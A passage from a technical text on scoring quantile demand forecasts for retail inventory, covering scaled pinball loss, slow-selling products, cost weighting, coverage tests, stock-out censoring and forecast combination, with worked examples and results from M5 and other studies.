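where *L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on product *i* and *s<sub>i</sub>* is its scale. The factor 1/*s<sub>i</sub>* is an importance weight. In the opening example, one unit of loss on the pen counts a hundred times as much as one unit on the detergent.

Scale also matters when several products share one set of combination weights. Suppose the shop gives one forecast a weight *w* and the other 1 − *w*, and the best *w* is 0.8 for the detergent and 0.2 for the pen. Near its minimum, each product's loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from its best weight. The detergent's loss grows a hundred times as fast because its demand and forecasts are a hundred times larger. Minimising the total raw loss therefore gives *w* = 0.79, almost the detergent's best weight, while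 minimising the total scaled loss gives 0.5.

Firms sometimes choose to give high-demand products more weight instead. *Goldilocks*, a study from Amazon, describes training neural networks on products sampled in proportion to their demand. Unless the training loss corrects for this, a product sampled ten times as often has ten times the influence on the model.

### The score of a zero forecast

Slow sellers are where a scaled score is easiest to misread. Take a product that sells one unit with probability *p* on any day, independently of other days, and otherwise sells none. Sales change from one day to the next if exactly one of the two days has a sale, so the expected one-step change is 2*p*(1 − *p*). A forecast of zero has an expected loss of τ*p*, and a forecast of one has an expected loss of (1 − τ)(1 − *p*). Dividing by the scale gives

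$$\text{zero: }\frac{\tau}{2(1-p)},\qquad \text{one: }\frac{1-\tau}{2p}.$$

At τ = 0.95 the scores are:

| Chance of a sale per day | Scale | Score of forecasting 0 | Score of forecasting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.48 | 2.50 |
| 2% | 0.039 | 0.48 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.180 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.420 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

When the chance of a sale is below 5%, the true 95% quantile is zero, and a forecast of zero has the lower score. That score never falls below 0.475, half of τ, however slowly the product sells. For normal demand that is independent from day to day, a perfect 95% forecast has an expected pinball loss of 0.103 standard deviations and the expected one-step change is 1.13 standard deviations, so the forecast scores 0.103/1.13, or 0.091. A perfect forecast for the slow product therefore scores about five times as high as one for the product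 with normal demand.

Scaling removes the units, but a low loss is still harder to achieve on some products than on others. If half of a shop's products are slow sellers with a scaled loss of 0.48 and the other half are steady sellers with a scaled loss of 0.091, the average is 0.29. Five sixths of that average comes from the slow sellers, on which no forecast could do better. A method that cut the loss on every steady seller by 20% would lower the average by only 3%.

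The other problem is that a forecast of zero can minimise the loss and still be useless to the shop. A product's daily 95% quantile can be zero while its weekly one is one unit, as with the earlier product that sold on 3% of days. A shop that orders weekly should score forecasts of total demand over the protection interval, because scoring daily quantiles will favour the method that forecasts zero.

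Long, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, worked with a large Indonesian online retailer whose sales are more intermittent than Walmart's. They warn that smooth series can dominate one kind of average and intermittent series the other, so they group products by how often they sell and how much the quantity varies, and evaluate each group separately. They also note that the series with the highest percentage errors are usually the intermittent ones, which matter least to the business.

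### Other choices of scale

The mean absolute one-step change is simple and can be computed before the test period begins. Its main weakness with daily data is that a weekly pattern inflates it. Suppose a product sells about 100 units on weekdays and 200 at weekends, with a standard deviation of 10 around each. The two predictable jumps each week raise the mean one-step change to about 37 units, while the mean change from the same day a week earlier is only about 11. A perfect forecast of the 95% quantile scores 0.028 on the one-step scale and 0.091 on the weekly scale, so under the M5 rule a product with a strong weekly pattern has less influence than an equally unpredictable one without it.

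*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses the seasonal version, dividing the quantile loss by the mean change from one season earlier, for example twelve months earlier for monthly data. The benchmark compares pretrained forecasting models on 100 tasks, including 20 datasets from retail. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report on a model for tabular data, compares that model with 29 methods on *fev-bench* using this loss.

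The formulas differ slightly between papers. Shchur and colleagues include a factor of two and sum the loss over quantile levels, while *On the Encoding of Calendar Features* prints an average over the levels, although it uses the same software. This doesn't affect rankings because the benchmark reports skill scores. A skill score is one minus the geometric mean, across tasks, of the ratio of a model's loss to that of a simple seasonal forecast. But comparing raw scores between papers could be badly misleading.

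*Automobile demand forecasting* (Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues, 2025) forecasts monthly orders for a German premium car maker and states that its denominator covers only periods with non-zero demand. This may just be its wording for the M5 rule on leading zeros. The restriction would hardly matter for the paper's data, which contain no intermittent series, but it matters a great deal for the slow product above. If the scale averages the changes on days with a sale, it rises from 0.039 to 0.98, and the score of a zero forecast falls from 0.48 to 0.02. If the scale uses the changes between successive sales, every change is zero because each sale is one unit, so the score is undefined.

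A scale can also come from a simple forecast at the same quantile level. Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025), in *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, divide a forecast's pinball loss by the loss that the quantile of past demand would have had on the training data. A score near 1 means the forecast did about as well as this simple rule did on past data. The score is usually above 1 because the simple rule was fitted to the data it was scored on. Each quantile level has its own scale, so losses at 50% and 99% are roughly comparable.

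The scaling works poorly on short histories. One of the paper's datasets, of car parts, has only 18 months of training data. With 18 observations, the 99% quantile is the largest one, and its training loss is 1% of the gap between the largest month and the average month. Dividing by that loss gives a score of 99 to a later month that exceeds the old maximum by the same gap. On this dataset, the past quantile itself averaged 4.32 at the 99% level, compared with 1.25 on M5 series with 1,941 days of data.

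The last common choice is to divide by total demand. AutoGluon, an open-source forecasting library, defines the weighted quantile loss as the total loss over all series divided by the total demand over all series. Large series contribute more, as its documentation warns, because all products share the same denominator. Dividing by it turns the loss into something like a percentage but leaves every ranking the same as with raw losses. *TimeRSI* (2026) also sums over series before dividing, and Shchur and colleagues report that most benchmarks, including the widely used GIFT-Eval, use the weighted quantile loss. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) instead divides each target's loss by that target's own total, which puts different targets on a common scale.

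Dividing a product's loss by its own demand in the test period can favor forecasts that are too low. Suppose demand is 100 in 90% of weeks and 400 in the other 10%, so the 95% quantile is 400. The expected loss is 28.5 for a forecast of 100 and 13.5 for a forecast of 400. Dividing each week's loss by that week's demand changes the expected scores to 0.071 and 0.135, so the forecast of 100 scores better. This happens because weeks with high demand, which a 95% forecast is meant to cover, get the smallest weight. The problem shrinks when the loss is divided by total demand over many weeks, and it disappears when the scale comes from training data.

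Here is the score of a correct 95% forecast under each of these scales for two products. The steady product has normally distributed daily demand with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, and the slow product sells one unit on 2% of days.

| Scale | Steady seller | Slow seller |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute one-step change | 0.091 | 0.48 |
| One-step changes on days with a sale only | 0.091 | 0.02 |
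| Training loss of the past 95% quantile | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The product's own mean demand | 0.021 | 0.95 |

Both forecasts are as good as possible in every row, yet the slow seller's contribution to an average ranges from a fifth to 46 times the steady seller's. Only the scale of Damato and colleagues treats the two alike, and only when the history is long enough.

### Why a high level needs its own score

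High levels contribute little to M5's nine-level average, much as they do to the continuous ranked probability score. For normal demand, the smallest expected losses at the nine levels add up to 1.677σ, and dividing them all by the same scale doesn't change their proportions. The 97.5% level contributes 0.058σ and the 99.5% level 0.014σ, together 4.3% of the total, while the median contributes 24%.

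So a forecast with twice the lowest possible loss at the two highest levels, and the lowest possible loss at the other seven, would have a nine-level average 4.3% above the minimum. A forecast with 5% more than the lowest possible loss at the five middle levels, and the lowest possible loss in the tails, would have an average 4.6% above the minimum and rank lower. But a shop holding stock for a 97.5% service level would want the second forecast.

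The benchmark of Shchur and colleagues scores quantiles from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, so it doesn't score anything above 90%. For normal demand, the 90% level makes up 6% of the total loss. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features* uses the same nine levels. A model could rank first on either set of scores with poor 95% and 99% quantiles.

The remedy is to report each high level separately. Damato and colleagues do this for 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and leave out levels below 50% because nearly all methods forecast zero there. *Evaluating quantile forecasts in the M5 uncertainty competition* (Chen, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) re-evaluates the M5 forecasts by quantile level and by aggregation level. *The cost of ensembling*, a study of retail forecasts for individual products, uses a scaled loss both at single levels and averaged over levels.

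### Weighting by cost

If each leftover unit of the detergent or the pen costs the shop $1 and each missing unit costs $19, the total cost is 20 times the pinball loss. Method A then costs $20 a week less than method B on the detergent and $5.60 more on the pen, so it saves the shop $14.40 a week, although its scaled average is worse. If the pen's unit costs were ten times higher, method B would save $56 a week on the pen and the shop should prefer it.

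What the shop pays in total is

$$\sum_i (b_i+h_i)\,L_{\tau_i},$$

with each product scored at its own critical ratio τ<sub>i</sub>. Scales don't appear in it. A firm that knows its unit costs has no reason to divide by anything, and dividing can distort the choice a great deal. For the slow seller with a 2% chance of a sale, forecasting one unit instead of zero raises the scaled loss by 0.77. The extra stock costs 60 cents a day. To raise its own score by as much, the steady seller with a standard deviation of 100 would need a forecast about 255 units too low, which costs roughly $1,700 a day. An unweighted average of scaled losses treats these two mistakes as equally bad.

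M5 weights each series by its recent dollar sales to account for its monetary value. HKUST's slides call dollar sales a good and objective proxy for a series' value to the company, and Makridakis and colleagues argue that a useful method has to be accurate on the series that bring in the most revenue. With both scaling and weighting, each unit of loss counts in proportion to price times recent sales divided by the scale. Suppose the steady and the slow seller have the same price. Mean demand divided by the scale is 4.4 for the steady seller and 0.51 for the slow one, so a unit of loss on the steady seller counts about nine times as much. Without the dollar weights, a unit on the slow seller would count about 2,900 times as much. If the two have the same unit costs, they should count equally, so the weights greatly reduce the distortion but reverse its direction.

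Price is also only a rough guide to the cost of a shortage. A television with a thin margin gets a large weight in M5, but the shop may lose little money when the television is out of stock. Nahrendorf and colleagues did not use revenue weights because such weights can distort results and the car maker needs accurate volumes for production planning.

Equal weights make most sense when the costs are unknown, which is common, or when the question is which method forecasts better in general. Cost weights also make the result depend on a few products. A single week in which demand for detergent exceeds the forecast by 300 units adds 285 to the raw loss, as much as a perfect forecast for the pen would accumulate in about 900 weeks. A comparison based on a year of such data may depend on two or three bad weeks for the best sellers. When the goal is to choose what to stock, that is a reason to collect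 more test data rather than switch to equal weights, because the money is concentrated in those products. A firm with rough cost estimates would do better to use them as weights and check the scaled scores product by product to find the items on which a method does badly.

### Zero scales, new products and shifted demand

The scale is zero if a product's sales never changed in the training data. Makridakis and colleagues point out that their scaled error is undefined only in this case. This is most likely for new products. A product with only three days of training data that sold two units each day has a scale of zero, and a product that made its first sale on the last day of training has no changes to average. Long and colleagues note that the score is invalid for such series.

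A scale near zero is worse than a scale of exactly zero, because the software still returns a score and the problem can go unnoticed. Suppose a product made one sale and then sold nothing for the remaining 199 days of the training data. Its scale is 1/199. If it sells one unit during the 28-day test period, a forecast of zero scores 6.8 at the 95% level, as much as 74 steady sellers with perfect forecasts combined. If it sells nothing, the score is 0. The average over a few hundred products could therefore depend on which of the slowest ones happened to sell. Shchur and colleagues mention this problem for intermittent series and report checking that it doesn't arise in their tasks, but a retailer's full catalogue will usually contain some products that sell this rarely.

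Dropping the products with tiny scales removes the newest and slowest-selling items, which are often the hardest to forecast. Setting a minimum scale keeps them, but the minimum is arbitrary. A third option is to sum the losses over a group of similar products and divide by the sum of their scales. A single small scale then cannot inflate the result, but the larger sellers in each group dominate it again, so the groups have to be fairly uniform.

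Scales also go out of date. If a product's demand and its variability grow tenfold after most of the training period, even a perfect forecast will score nearly ten times as high as before, and the product will count for far more in the average. A product in decline will count for almost nothing. The M5 rule strengthens this effect for growing products, because the dollar weight comes from the last 28 days and the scale comes from the whole history. A unit of loss on such a product can count up to ten times as much as on a product with the same price and current sales that has always sold at that level.

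Using only recent data for the scale fixes this for fast sellers. For slow sellers, the scale can again be zero, because a product with a 2% chance of selling on any day has a 57% chance of no sales in 28 days.

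## Comparing forecasts at the 95% and 99% levels

The M5 competition tested forecasts over 28 days. In that time, daily demand exceeds a correct 95% forecast on about 1.4 days and a correct 99% forecast on about 0.3 days. One or two days can therefore decide the average loss of a single product, and at the 99% level there is usually no such day at all. The table shows the effect for normal demand that is independent from day to day:

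| Quantile level | Expected exceedances in 28 days | Chance of none | Standard error of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 0% | 14% of the loss |
| 80% | 5.6 | 0.2% | 16% |
| 95% | 1.4 | 24% | 21% |
| 99% | 0.28 | 75% | 32% |

Few exceedances also tilt the comparison towards the lower of two forecasts. For forecasts $q_1 < q_2$ of the same quantile, the definition of the pinball loss gives

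$$L_\tau(q_1,y)-L_\tau(q_2,y)=\min\bigl(\max(y-q_1,0),\,q_2-q_1\bigr)-(1-\tau)(q_2-q_1).$$

The first term on the right is the number of units of demand that fall between the two forecasts. Suppose two 95% forecasts are 10 units apart. On a day when demand stays below both, the lower forecast's loss is 0.5 smaller, and on a day when demand exceeds both, its loss is 9.5 larger. Over 28 days, the lower forecast has the smaller total loss if demand exceeds both on only one day. At the 99% level the differences are 0.1 and 9.9, so the lower forecast has the smaller total loss if demand stays below both on all 28 days.

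Suppose one method gives the correct 99% quantile of daily demand, and another gives the 95% quantile by mistake. A shop that used the second method would run out five times as often, and the method's expected pinball loss at the 99% level is 40% higher. The second method would still have the lower loss in about 37% of 28-day tests, but in less than 1% of tests that cover a full year.

### Designing the comparison

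The easiest way to get more test data is to use rolling forecast origins. The shop fits each method on the data available a year ago and forecasts demand over the protection interval, then moves forward one week and repeats this until it reaches the present. A single 28-day test covers only one month, while 52 weekly origins cover promotions, holidays and quiet periods. If the protection interval is three weeks, neighboring forecasts share two weeks of demand, so 52 origins provide fewer than 52 independent tests.

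The shop should then compare the methods period by period on the same demand, because much of the noise in the loss comes from demand itself and cancels in the difference. Suppose demand is normal with a standard deviation of 100 units, and one 95% forecast is correct while another is 50 units too high. The expected difference in loss reaches twice its standard error after about 250 days. Testing the two forecasts on different days would take about 720 days for each. At the 99% level, the same 50-unit error takes about 770 days to detect, even when both forecasts are tested on the same days.

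No product has that much relevant history, so the shop has to pool products. This helps less than the number of products suggests, because a heat wave or a holiday raises demand for many of them at once. If the loss differences of two products in the same week have correlation ρ, then *m* products are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, a hundred products are worth 17 and a thousand are worth 19.6. No number of products is worth more than 20. After the first hundred or so, extra weeks are much more useful than extra products.

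A bootstrap can take this into account if it resamples weeks instead of products:

1. For each week, average the loss difference between the two methods over all products, using the scales or cost weights the shop has chosen. This gives 52 numbers.
2. Draw blocks of, say, four consecutive weeks at random, with replacement, until there are 52 weeks again, and take the average.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the averages is a 95% interval for the difference.

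The bootstrap keeps all the products in a week together, so the interval reflects their shared ups and downs, and the blocks do the same for neighboring weeks. If the interval includes zero, the data do not show which method is better. The bootstrap can't make up for a short test, because 28 days contain only four weekly blocks, which allow 35 different resamples.

Published comparisons often test across series instead. In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, Bai and Chu (2025) calculate each method's mean scaled loss on every series, then run a paired t-test and a paired rank test. They adjust the results for the number of rivals and count a comparison as decided only when both tests agree. Without the adjustment, ten independent tests at the 5% level against equally good rivals would have about a 40% chance of showing at least one false difference. But these tests assume that the series are independent,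 so one unusual month that affects thousands of spare parts can produce a very small p-value.

Their two tests can also disagree. On M5 data, the method that Bai and Chu propose had a lower mean loss than four simple alternatives. The rank test found a clear difference, but the t-test did not, because a few series had very large differences. A firm should rely on an interval for the mean, because its stock budget depends on the total across all series, while a rank test only shows which method usually has the lower loss.

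Rankings can be unstable even with tens of thousands of series. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, split the 30,490 product–store series of M5 into random halves 76 times and ranked the same point-forecast submissions on each half. Under the official measure, the average rank correlation between halves was 0.56 for the top 50 methods and 0.29 for the top five. On the product–store series alone, the correlation for the top 50 was 0.93. A few large aggregate series had caused most of the instability. Both halves covered the same 28 days, so even a correlation of 0.93 does not show that the ranking would hold in the next month.

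### Coverage and its tests

Coverage is the share of periods in which demand did not exceed the forecast, and it should be close to τ. If periods are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n}}.$$

If a 95% forecast is calibrated and days are independent, the standard error of its observed coverage is 4.1 percentage points after 28 days and 1.1 points after a year. For a 99% forecast, it is 1.9 points after 28 days and 0.5 points after a year.

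In 1998 the economist Peter Christoffersen proposed tests that are now standard for forecasts of financial risk. One checks whether exceedances occur at the right rate. With *x* exceedances in *n* periods, the statistic is

$$LR_{uc}=2\left[x\ln\frac{x/n}{1-\tau}+(n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{\tau}\right],$$

and a value above 3.84 rejects correct coverage at the 5% level. In a 28-day test of a 95% forecast, no exceedances gives 2.87, four gives 3.46 and five gives 6.04, so the test rejects only from five upwards. A forecast with a true coverage of 90%, which means twice the intended stock-outs, fails only 14% of the time. A forecast of a million units a day would always pass.

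Christoffersen's test of independence checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another exceedance. Suppose a 95% forecast has 10 exceedances in 200 days, in two runs of five days each, perhaps during two promotions. Its coverage is exactly 95%, but an exceedance follows 1% of ordinary days and 80% of exceedances. The test statistic is 47, above the same critical value of 3.84, so the test rejects independence. The third test adds the two statistics and compares the sum with 5.99. When the forecast covers several periods, neighboring forecasts share some of their demand, so exceedances will cluster even if the forecast is correct, and the shop should test only forecasts that don't overlap.

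A forecast can pass all these tests and still be useless. Suppose daily demand has mean 500 and standard deviation 100, and a shop forecasts 10,000 units on a random 95% of days and zero on the rest. Demand exceeds the forecast on a random 5% of days, so the forecast passes Christoffersen's tests as often as a correct one does. Its expected pinball loss at the 95% level is 475, compared with 10.3 for the correct forecast of 664 units.

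Real forecasts can also have similar coverage but different losses, though the effect is milder. Damato and colleagues found that three methods had correct coverage at the 95% level on M5: the quantile of past sales, with a scaled loss of 1.39; a statistical model called iETS, with 1.97; and their own method, TweedieGP, with 1.16. TweedieGP fits a flexible curve to each product and uses a distribution with a spike at zero and a long upper tail. Its forecasts followed each product's demand more closely than those of the other two methods.

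*Beyond Pinball Loss* proves that for any quantile model with perfect average coverage on a finite dataset, some other model has a lower pinball loss on that dataset and worse coverage. A firm should therefore report both loss and coverage. The loss is the better basis for choosing between forecasts, while coverage helps to diagnose what is wrong with a forecast. For example, a 95% forecast with a high loss and 88% coverage is probably too low.

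Slow sellers need a different benchmark for coverage. As Damato and colleagues point out, coverage can't be lower than the share of periods with no demand. A part with no orders in 97% of months has at least 97% coverage at every quantile level, including the median, and this is not an error in the forecast. If a method produces a whole distribution, the shop can compare coverage with the probability the method gave to demand at or below the forecast.

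### Upper quantiles or the whole distribution

Forecasters have disagreed for twenty years about what to score when demand is intermittent. Willemain (2006), in *Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demands*, argued for scoring the whole distribution, using a chi-square statistic to compare how often each level of demand occurred with its forecast frequency. In the same issue of *Foresight*, Boylan and Syntetos (2006), in *Accuracy and Accuracy Implication Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, argued that the right metric depends on the firm's inventory rules, and they wanted firms to measure the effects on stock and service separately from forecast accuracy. For inventory work they preferred upper quantiles, though Stephan Kolassa later warned against relying on a single quantile.

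Here is an example of how the two approaches can disagree. The table gives a product's true weekly demand and two forecasts of it:

| Weekly demand | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 80% | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| Forecast A | 70% | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| Forecast B | 80% | 13% | 7% | 0% |

Forecast B is closer to the truth overall. Its expected discrete ranked probability score is 0.0037 above the minimum, compared with 0.0104 for forecast A. But B leaves out the occasional order for six units, so its 99% quantile is 2, while A's is 6, which is correct. The expected pinball loss at that level is 0.136 for B and 0.056 for A, so a shop with a critical ratio of 99% would pay 2.4 times as much if it followed B.

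The chi-square statistic has a similar problem. A common rule of thumb is that each category should have at least five expected observations. In two years of weekly data, the order for six units should occur about three times, so the forecaster would have to merge it with the orders for two units, which would hide the error that matters for stock.

The best argument for scoring the whole distribution is that every period provides some information about its middle, but very few provide any about the 99% quantile. If the test period is short, a score for the whole distribution may pick the better method more reliably, provided that methods that are good in the middle are also good in the tail. That assumption is doubtful for retail data. *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, which uses M5 data, concludes that the best method depends on the quantile of interest. A reasonable compromise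 is to score the target level along with its neighbors, for example 90%, 95% and 97.5% for a 95% target, and to distrust a winner that does badly at those neighbors. Large-scale evidence is scarce. *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, a 2025 review, notes that forecasting competitions still lack clear results on extreme quantiles.

### When zero is the best forecast

For a product that sells one unit at a time, a forecast of zero had the lower 95% score when the chance of a sale was below 5%. More generally, for orders of any size, zero is the best possible forecast at level τ whenever the chance of zero demand is at least τ, because the first unit would be left over too often to justify stocking it.

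This affects a large part of real catalogues. One dataset that Damato and colleagues use contains monthly demand for 5,000 Royal Air Force (RAF) aircraft spare parts. The median part had no demand in about 90% of months. So the 90% quantile of past demand is zero for roughly half of the parts, and a method that never stocks them will score well in a comparison that stops at 90%.

Bai and Chu averaged the scaled pinball loss over five levels from 10% to 90%. On the RAF parts, a forecast of zero for every part and month scored 0.267, better than every real method. Their own method, EBB, came closest at 0.268. It improves the forecast for a sparse product by using information from other products. Morlidge (2015), in *Measuring the Quality of Intermittent-Demand Forecasts*, warns that many software packages select methods for such products using common accuracy metrics, which can lead to bad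 choices.

In an appendix, Bai and Chu score the levels above 90%, on the RAF parts and on a dataset of car parts:

| Method | RAF 95% | RAF 97.5% | RAF 99% | Car parts 95% | Car parts 97.5% | Car parts 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.507 | 0.520 | 0.529 | 0.710 | 0.729 | 0.740 |
| EBB | 0.461 | 0.364 | 0.246 | 0.365 | 0.251 | 0.144 |
| TweedieGP | 0.462 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.355 | 0.222 | 0.128 |
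| AutoARIMA | 0.460 | 0.395 | 0.356 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| Conformal ADIDA | 0.493 | 0.579 | 0.557 | 0.384 | 0.275 | 0.159 |

The zero forecast no longer has the lowest loss at 95%, and at 99% its loss on the RAF parts is more than twice that of the best methods. Its loss rises in proportion to τ, while the loss of a good forecast falls as the level rises. The 95% results alone still show little difference between the methods. TweedieGP is only 9% better than the zero forecast at that level, although the two lead to very different stock levels for many parts.

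In Bai and Chu's results for the RAF parts, all five conformal methods score worse than the zero forecast at 97.5%, and three of them still do at 99%. This contradicts their statement that, from 95% upwards, every method that models demand beats the zero forecast. Conformal methods, such as conformal ADIDA, build quantiles by adding past forecast errors to a point forecast. They need many past errors to locate a high quantile, but each RAF part has only 72 months of training data, and the 99% quantile of 72 errors is just the largest one.

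Damato and colleagues tested more datasets at the high levels. NegBinGP is their second method, which replaces TweedieGP's distribution with a negative binomial. They divide each loss by the training loss of the past quantile, so the scores are comparable within a row but not with those in the previous table. Each cell gives the scaled loss at 95% and then at 99%:

| Dataset | Past quantile | iETS | NegBinGP | TweedieGP |
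|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 1.39 / 1.25 | 1.97 / 3.23 | 1.19 / 1.16 | 1.16 / 1.16 |
| Online retail | 2.33 / 3.02 | 2.73 / 4.30 | 2.25 / 3.22 | 2.23 / 2.98 |
| Car parts, 18 months of data | 1.84 / 4.32 | 1.74 / 3.16 | 1.65 / 2.45 | 1.62 / 2.56 |
| Car parts, 45 months of data | 1.32 / 1.86 | 1.54 / 3.11 | 1.17 / 1.65 | 1.19 / 1.56 |
| RAF parts | 1.24 / 2.12 | 1.39 / 3.72 | 1.24 / 2.21 | 1.26 / 2.09 |

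TweedieGP has or ties for the lowest loss in seven of the ten comparisons. Its margin over the past quantile is wide on M5 but almost disappears on the RAF parts, where there is little pattern to learn. The ranking of iETS changes sharply with the level, so a firm that stocks to 99% could choose badly by comparing methods at 90%. On the RAF parts, iETS has the lowest loss of all the methods at 90% (1.06) but one of the highest at 99%, almost 80% above TweedieGP's.

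### M5 results by quantile level

M5 scored nine levels up to 99.5%, and Chen and colleagues contrasted the results at each level with theoretical predictions. Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting with trees*, print the losses for the product–store series. They compare the top entries with two neural networks, DeepAR and MQCNN, that anyone can run from a public software library. DeepAR appears here with a negative binomial distribution:

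| Quantile level | Winner | Runner-up | DeepAR | MQCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| 75% | 0.687 | 0.722 | 0.699 | 0.709 |
| 97.5% | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.202 | 0.213 |
| 99.5% | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.084 |
| Average of all nine | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.347 | 0.351 |

The relative gaps between forecasts are widest at the highest quantile levels. The runner-up was 1% better than the winner at the median but 40% worse at 99.5%. MQCNN was 2% worse than the winner at the median and about 50% worse at 99.5%. The 99.5% level contributes less than 2% of the nine-level total, so the average hardly reflects the gaps there.

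By default, DeepAR assumes a Student-t distribution, which has very long tails. With this default, its loss was 10% above the winner's at the median and more than five times the winner's at the 99.5% level. The long tails probably pushed the highest quantiles far above any plausible sales. Switching to a negative binomial removed most of the gap.

There were over 850,000 product–store forecasts at each level, so a correct 99.5% forecast would have had about 4,300 exceedances. That is easily enough to distinguish a loss of 0.055 from one of 0.084, but all the forecasts covered the same 28 days in the spring of 2016.

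Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, tested how closely very simple methods could match this performance. One method used the quantiles of each product's entire sales history, rounded to whole units, and ignored trend, price and season. It scored 0.312 on the competition's weighted scaled pinball loss for the product–store series. Taking the quantiles separately for each weekday gave 0.310, and a Poisson distribution with the same mean as past sales gave 0.360. (These scores use the dollar weights, so they can't be compared with those in the table above.) Kolassa found the better simple methods competitive with the top 50 entries on these series, although they did badly on aggregate sales.

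The Poisson distribution does worse because its variance equals its mean, and retail sales usually vary more than that. In Kolassa's results, 90% of the Poisson forecasts of the 97.5% quantile were six units or fewer, compared with 80% of the forecasts from past quantiles. A firm should include past quantiles as a benchmark in every comparison, and has no reason to replace them with a complex method that doesn't perform better at the target level. Where stores order in full packs, even a better forecast may not change the order.

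### Sales recorded during a stock-out

All these scores use recorded sales, which give only a lower bound on demand when the product ran out. Statisticians call such records censored. Suppose daily demand has mean 500 and standard deviation 100, and the shop has always started the day with 600 units. It sold out on 16% of days. The true 95% quantile is 664 units. The table compares that forecast with a forecast of 600:

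| | Forecast of 600 | Forecast of 664 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss against recorded sales | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Average loss against true demand | 13.3 | 10.3 |
| Coverage of recorded sales | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage of true demand | 84% | 95% |

The lower forecast does much better when scored against sales, and it also has perfect coverage. Sales never exceed 600, the shop's old stock level, so 600 is the 95% quantile of sales and the best-scoring forecast. A firm that chooses forecasts this way will keep confirming its past stocking decisions.

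Dropping the days with a stock-out makes things worse, because those days have the highest demand. The 95% quantile of the remaining days is about 584 units.

It is better to select days by their opening stock than by whether the product sold out. The formula at the start of this section shows that the difference in loss between two forecasts depends only on demand up to the higher forecast. If the shop opened with at least that many units, recorded sales give the exact difference, even if it later sold out. In the example, the shop needs days that started with at least 664 units, which is another use for a few weeks of deliberately high stock. Selecting days this way assumes that the shop did not raise its stock on those days because it expected unusual demand.

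The other remedy is to change the loss. Ye, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce*, do this at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and online retail company. Let *R* be sales on a day with a stock-out, and let τ<sub>*R*</sub> be the probability that demand is at most *R*. If the forecast quantile lies above *R*, nobody knows whether demand exceeded it. The method therefore splits the record in two. It gives the recorded value the weight

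$$w=\frac{\tau-\tau_R}{1-\tau_R}$$

and moves the rest of the weight to a very large number, as if demand had been huge. For the shop above, τ<sub>*R*</sub> is 84%, so at τ = 0.95 about 68% of the record stays at 600 units. The true value of τ<sub>*R*</sub> is unknown, so the method estimates it from the current model, retrains, and repeats. It treats sales during promotions in a similar way, as an upper limit on ordinary demand. That would be the wrong target for a firm that needs to stock the promotion itself.

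Ye and colleagues prove that the true quantile minimizes the expected reweighted loss if the weights are correct and stock levels are unrelated to demand after accounting for the model's inputs. However, other forecasts may minimize it too, because in their proof any two forecasts above the stock level have the same expected loss. If a shop always stocks 600 units, the method can show that 600 is not too high, but not whether to stock 664 or 900.

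They also adapt the coverage check by spreading each censored record over the range of quantile levels where demand could have been. In 500 simulations with known demand, they ranked models by true calibration error, which measures how far coverage is from the intended levels. The ordinary calibration error, computed from censored records, had a rank correlation of −0.26 with the true ranking, so it tended to rank worse models higher. The correlation was 0.60 using only uncensored records and 0.84 using the adapted check.

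The evidence for the forecasts is weaker. In the simulations, the new method's true calibration error was 0.486, against 0.492 for leaving out the censored records, and its continuous ranked probability score on true demand was about 8% lower. In Meituan's data, stock-outs affected 18.5% of the 18 million records from its online supermarket and 19.8% of the 8.5 million from its group-buying service. True demand is unknown in these data, and the test covered only four days. In a seven-day live trial, the new method reduced overstock by 8% compared with the existing system, at the same stock-out rate. Ye and colleagues give no separate results for the 95% or 99% level.

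As they note, the M5 data do not mark stock-outs, so some zeros and low sales that come from empty shelves look like low demand. The M5 scores at 97.5% and 99.5% therefore probably favor forecasts that are somewhat too low for demand. Anyone who uses M5 to choose a method for high service levels should repeat the comparison on their own records, including opening stock.

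## Training combination weights on the loss

A shop that has several forecasts of the same quantile can combine them by multiplying each forecast by a weight and adding the results. It uses the weights that would have given the lowest pinball loss on past demand. Clive Granger and others suggested combining quantile forecasts in this way in 1989. Early applications were mainly in finance, and Trapero and colleagues knew of no earlier use for safety stock when they published theirs in 2018.

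Training on this loss matters because other losses lead to different weights. Suppose a shop's weekly demand over ten weeks was 8, 12, 10, 15, 9, 11, 20, 10, 13 and 12 units. The shop wants the 90% quantile, which forecast A puts at 14 every week and forecast B puts at 20. With a weight of *w* on A and 1 − *w* on B, the combined forecast is 20 − 6*w*. Mean demand is 12, which is below both forecasts, so training on squared error gives all the weight to A, the lower one. With 14 units in stock each week, the shop would have run out in two of the ten weeks, twice as often as it intended.

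Training on a score for the whole distribution has the same problem to a lesser degree, since a forecast can be closer to the truth overall but worse at the quantile that sets the stock. The weights that minimize the pinball loss at the critical ratio also minimize the single-period cost. Wang and colleagues train some of their weights on simulated inventory cost instead, which gives the same weights.

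This shows that the pinball loss is the right objective, but it is harder to tell whether a shop has enough data to find good weights.

### Splitting the data

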